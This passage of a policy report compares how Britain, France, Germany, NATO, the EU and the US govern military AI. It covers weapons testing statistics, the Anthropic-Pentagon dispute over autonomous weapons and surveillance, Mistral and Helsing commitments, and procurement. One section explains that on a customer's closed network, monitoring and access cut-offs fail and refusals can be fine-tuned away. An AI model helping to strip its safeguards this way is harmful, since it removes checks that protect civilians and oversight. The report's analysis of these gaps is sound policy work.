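| Germany | no weapon wholly beyond human control | legal review of new weapons | no public AI rule | ministry, parliament's defense committee | review binds, the rest is political |
| NATO | clear human responsibility | certification standard unfinished in late 2024 | no public AI rule | NATO bodies, for NATO projects | political commitment |

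International humanitarian law binds all of these countries, whatever their AI policies. Britain, France and Germany have also ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires a legal review of every new weapon. The United States has not, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules.

### Testing and the pace of updates

JSP 936 has the most demanding public rules on testing. A separate team must verify a model on data its developers did not use. Testers must try inputs outside the conditions the system was built for. After any retraining, they must check both new and existing behavior.

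These tests take time. Suppose a model must mistake a civilian truck for a military one less than once in a thousand times. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single mistake, because a model that failed once in a thousand would pass that many only 5 percent of the time:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If the model changed every month, testers would have to run 100 trials a day. They could do that in a simulator, but would struggle to do it on a test range with real vehicles. Hegseth's 30-day target covers commercial general-purpose models, for which testers would first have to agree on what counts as a mistake.

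British practice is looser than the directive. In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence calls much of the directive an "ideal end state" because the supporting tools were not ready, and projects can adjust requirements they cannot meet. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the officers responsible for carrying out the directive. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have sped up British procurement but not necessarily made it suitable for AI, and recommends redesigning the contracts.

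In February 2023, NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a common responsible AI certification standard for the alliance's members, which it planned to finish that year. According to JSP 936, the board was still developing it in November 2024. NATO's 2026 clearance of Maven covered security on its classified network, not whether the software meets the alliance's AI principles.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a 106-page white paper by a working group. It covers definitions, law, requirements and example uses. EU defense ministries approved it on 9 December 2024, according to its listing at Delft University of Technology. It could give ministries a shared vocabulary, but it is not binding.

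The published rules are weakest on what happens after a failure. If a British unit found that an update made its software mistake ambulances for troop carriers, it would have to take the system out of use until the right officials had reviewed it, but JSP 936 does not require it to warn a French brigade running the same software. The Senate draft would create a single record of failures and near misses, but only for American forces.

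No outside regulator audits military AI in any of these countries. In Britain, each large branch of the defense ministry must send a top ministry official a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. The German parliament's defense committee can investigate on its own initiative, which gives it more formal power than most legislatures have, but its members would need technical help to investigate a neural network.

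### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks when Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" language. The company refused to drop its bans on using Claude to power fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance inside the United States. Pentagon officials said they planned neither, but that the law should decide such questions rather than a supplier.

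On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes what followed. Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

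The two sides were partly using different definitions. According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic drew its line at weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons also includes those that a person supervises and can stop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a gap in American policy, and argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

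They also disagreed about facts. Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which testing could in principle confirm or refute. techUK's *The UK's Defence AI Sovereignty Gap Is Assurance* points out that the Pentagon had no independent way to evaluate the model, so the question could not be settled, and adds that Britain is more exposed than the United States. techUK is a trade association whose members would gain from more spending on testing, but the lack of independent evaluation is a real problem. Better reliability would not resolve the dispute over surveillance, because a perfectly reliable model would make surveillance worse.

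Company limits have a serious drawback for a democracy, because voters can remove a defense minister but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier that disagrees with a war could in theory obstruct it. But the developer usually knows the model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and its refusal may be the only warning a commander gets.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It announced limits that resembled Anthropic's but accepted use for all lawful purposes. Under the published language, OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date. How much protection this gives after any update to the directive depends on whether the 2023 version still applies, which a court might have to decide.

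### What Mistral and Helsing promise

A company can limit how its model is used by banning certain uses in the contract, training the model to refuse, monitoring requests on its servers, or cutting the customer off. Monitoring and cutting off access stop working once the model runs on the customer's closed network. An engineer there can also fine-tune the refusals away, which leaves only the contract.

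When Mistral publishes weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, it also gives up contractual control over how they are used. A police force could build a surveillance tool on such a model without Mistral's permission. Mistral could forbid this in the terms of its other licenses. But Mistral and the French ministry have not published what their agreement allows, and as far as is known, Mistral has made no public promise about it comparable to Anthropic's two limits. The terms already matter in practice because the partnership covers work on the robot unit Pendragon.

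Helsing has been more specific, though its promise is still ambiguous. When it presented the HX-2 drone in December 2024, it promised that a human operator could stay "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". A person in the loop approves each strike, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Helsing also advertised that the drone could search for and engage targets without a signal or a continuous data connection. An operator with no connection can do neither, so the promise holds in that case only if the critical decision comes before the connection is lost.

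The company's pledge to sell only to democracies restricts who can buy its software but not how buyers use it. It would not stop an elected government from using the software on its own citizens.

### One model under two systems of oversight

Mistral Large 4 probably passed the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk during training. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to check such a model itself. It can demand documents from Mistral, test the model or hire independent experts to do so, and require access to it, including the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order Mistral to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

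If the French ministry fine-tunes a copy of Large 4 on Asgard to help analysts rank targets, the Commission's oversight ends at that point, and the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, checks its own work.

A flaw found on one side can then go unfixed on the other. If the Commission ordered Mistral to withdraw Large 4 because of a dangerous flaw, the ministry's copy would keep running, and the Act would not require the ministry to repair it. If AMIAD's testers found the flaw first, the Act would not require them to tell the Commission. Secrecy rules might also stop them from telling Mistral, in which case hospitals and banks would go on using the flawed model.

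France could close part of this gap with little effort. AMIAD could run the public model's safety tests on the tuned version and compare the results. It would learn, for instance, whether fine-tuning had made the model more likely to invent a source. INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, could repeat the work. The prime minister's national security secretariat helps steer INESIA, so its experts should get security clearance more easily than a team from Brussels.

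The gap exists in the United States too. American government testers examine commercial models under agreements with the developers, and the Pentagon evaluates its own versions.

### Published safety assessments

Outsiders have found Mistral's safety work weaker than that of leading American laboratories, though most of their evidence is old. In October 2024 SaferAI scored companies' risk management out of 5, giving Anthropic 2.2, OpenAI 1.6, Google DeepMind 1.5 and Mistral 0.1. The scores measured published policies, so a company that did careful work without publishing it would have scored badly.

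When Enkrypt AI tested model behavior for a 2025 report, two older Mistral models were 18 to 40 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Mistral has since replaced both of its models.

Mistral published its own results for Large 4. The American laboratories publish far more with each major release, and their reports often run to more than a hundred pages and include tests by outside groups. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires it to send the Commission a safety report on any model with systemic risk, so the Commission will know more than the public does.

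None of these assessments covers a version adapted for American or European armed forces. In 2025, Anthropic announced models for American national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material, but it did not publish a comparable safety report on them.

### A summit and a decision in Geneva

At the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration of 20 principles, according to Reuters. The principles include human responsibility for AI weapons and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed, but the United States and China did not. The United States and about 60 other countries had supported the blueprint from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, which means that many of those other countries also did not sign the new declaration.

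The other place is the UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva, where 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments agreed to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

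A binding treaty that the United States did not join could split military AI standards, which national rules have not done. This happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which most of Europe joined and the United States did not, so allied armies had to plan around different rules on mines. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because of the threat from Russia. The governments closest to Russia might be as reluctant to give up drones that can pick their own targets.

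### Which differences are new

Most of the differences in the rules are older than the sovereignty effort. The protocol on weapons reviews dates from 1977 and the first version of Directive 3000.09 from 2012. Britain issued JSP 936 in November 2024, and EU ministries approved the white paper the following month, half a year before the EU created its SAFE loans. Britain has the strictest published rules and is also one of Palantir's largest European customers, so buying American software evidently did not require it to adopt American rules.

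The new differences come mainly from decisions Washington made in 2026. Trump and Hegseth aimed these decisions at American bureaucracy and suppliers, and there is no sign that either was reacting to European defense AI. It is harder to tell how far practice has changed, because neither side publishes the tests its weapons must pass.

The sovereignty effort has changed who enforces limits on military use of AI. A French officer using Claude through Anthropic's servers would work under the company's limits, while one using a Mistral model on the ministry's own network works under the ministry's alone. European governments took over enforcement by buying models they can run themselves, and Washington is trying to do so by contract. Either approach means one fewer outside check on the armed forces.

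EU funding has had mixed effects on safety standards, because the European Defence Fund and EDIP attach conditions on human control to their grants, but the much larger SAFE program has none.

### Raising standards through contracts

Some analysts think European buyers could use their purchases to tighten standards. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that before asking for bids, a ministry should turn its principles into requirements that suppliers can test. Bias mitigation, for example, could become a maximum error rate on images from a region where the army expects to fight. The contract would then specify what evidence the supplier must deliver and who is responsible if the system fails. Goussac and Boulanin also want ministries to publish these expectations, so that a start-up can design for them instead of rebuilding its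 product later.

Britain has partly done this. JSP 936 requires teams to demand evidence of a supplier's competence and directs them to check whether foreign export controls would stop the ministry from modifying a system. It applies the same standard of confidence to AI the ministry buys as to AI it builds. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook from the Defence AI Centre as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

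European suppliers may be easier to influence than American ones. A young company such as Stark depends on a few European governments, whereas OpenAI could lose any one European ministry with little effect on its business. If Germany and the Netherlands ordered the same drone and required the same 3,000 trials, they could split the cost and both use the results. A French or German supplier could also show its code to inspectors without US government permission.

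But ministries want to buy AI quickly, and Goussac and Boulanin accept that safeguards can slow a purchase. They found it difficult to establish how governments apply their principles in fast purchases. Purchases under SAFE need no contract notice, so outsiders have less chance to see what a ministry required. Many ministries also lack people who can judge a supplier's evidence.

Germany's purchase of strike drones suggests how this works in practice. Parliament's budget committee approved the order from Stark a few months after the company's drone reportedly failed trials. Later tests may have gone better, but no results have been published. The contract allows much larger orders, so the ministry can still make those conditional on meeting published requirements.
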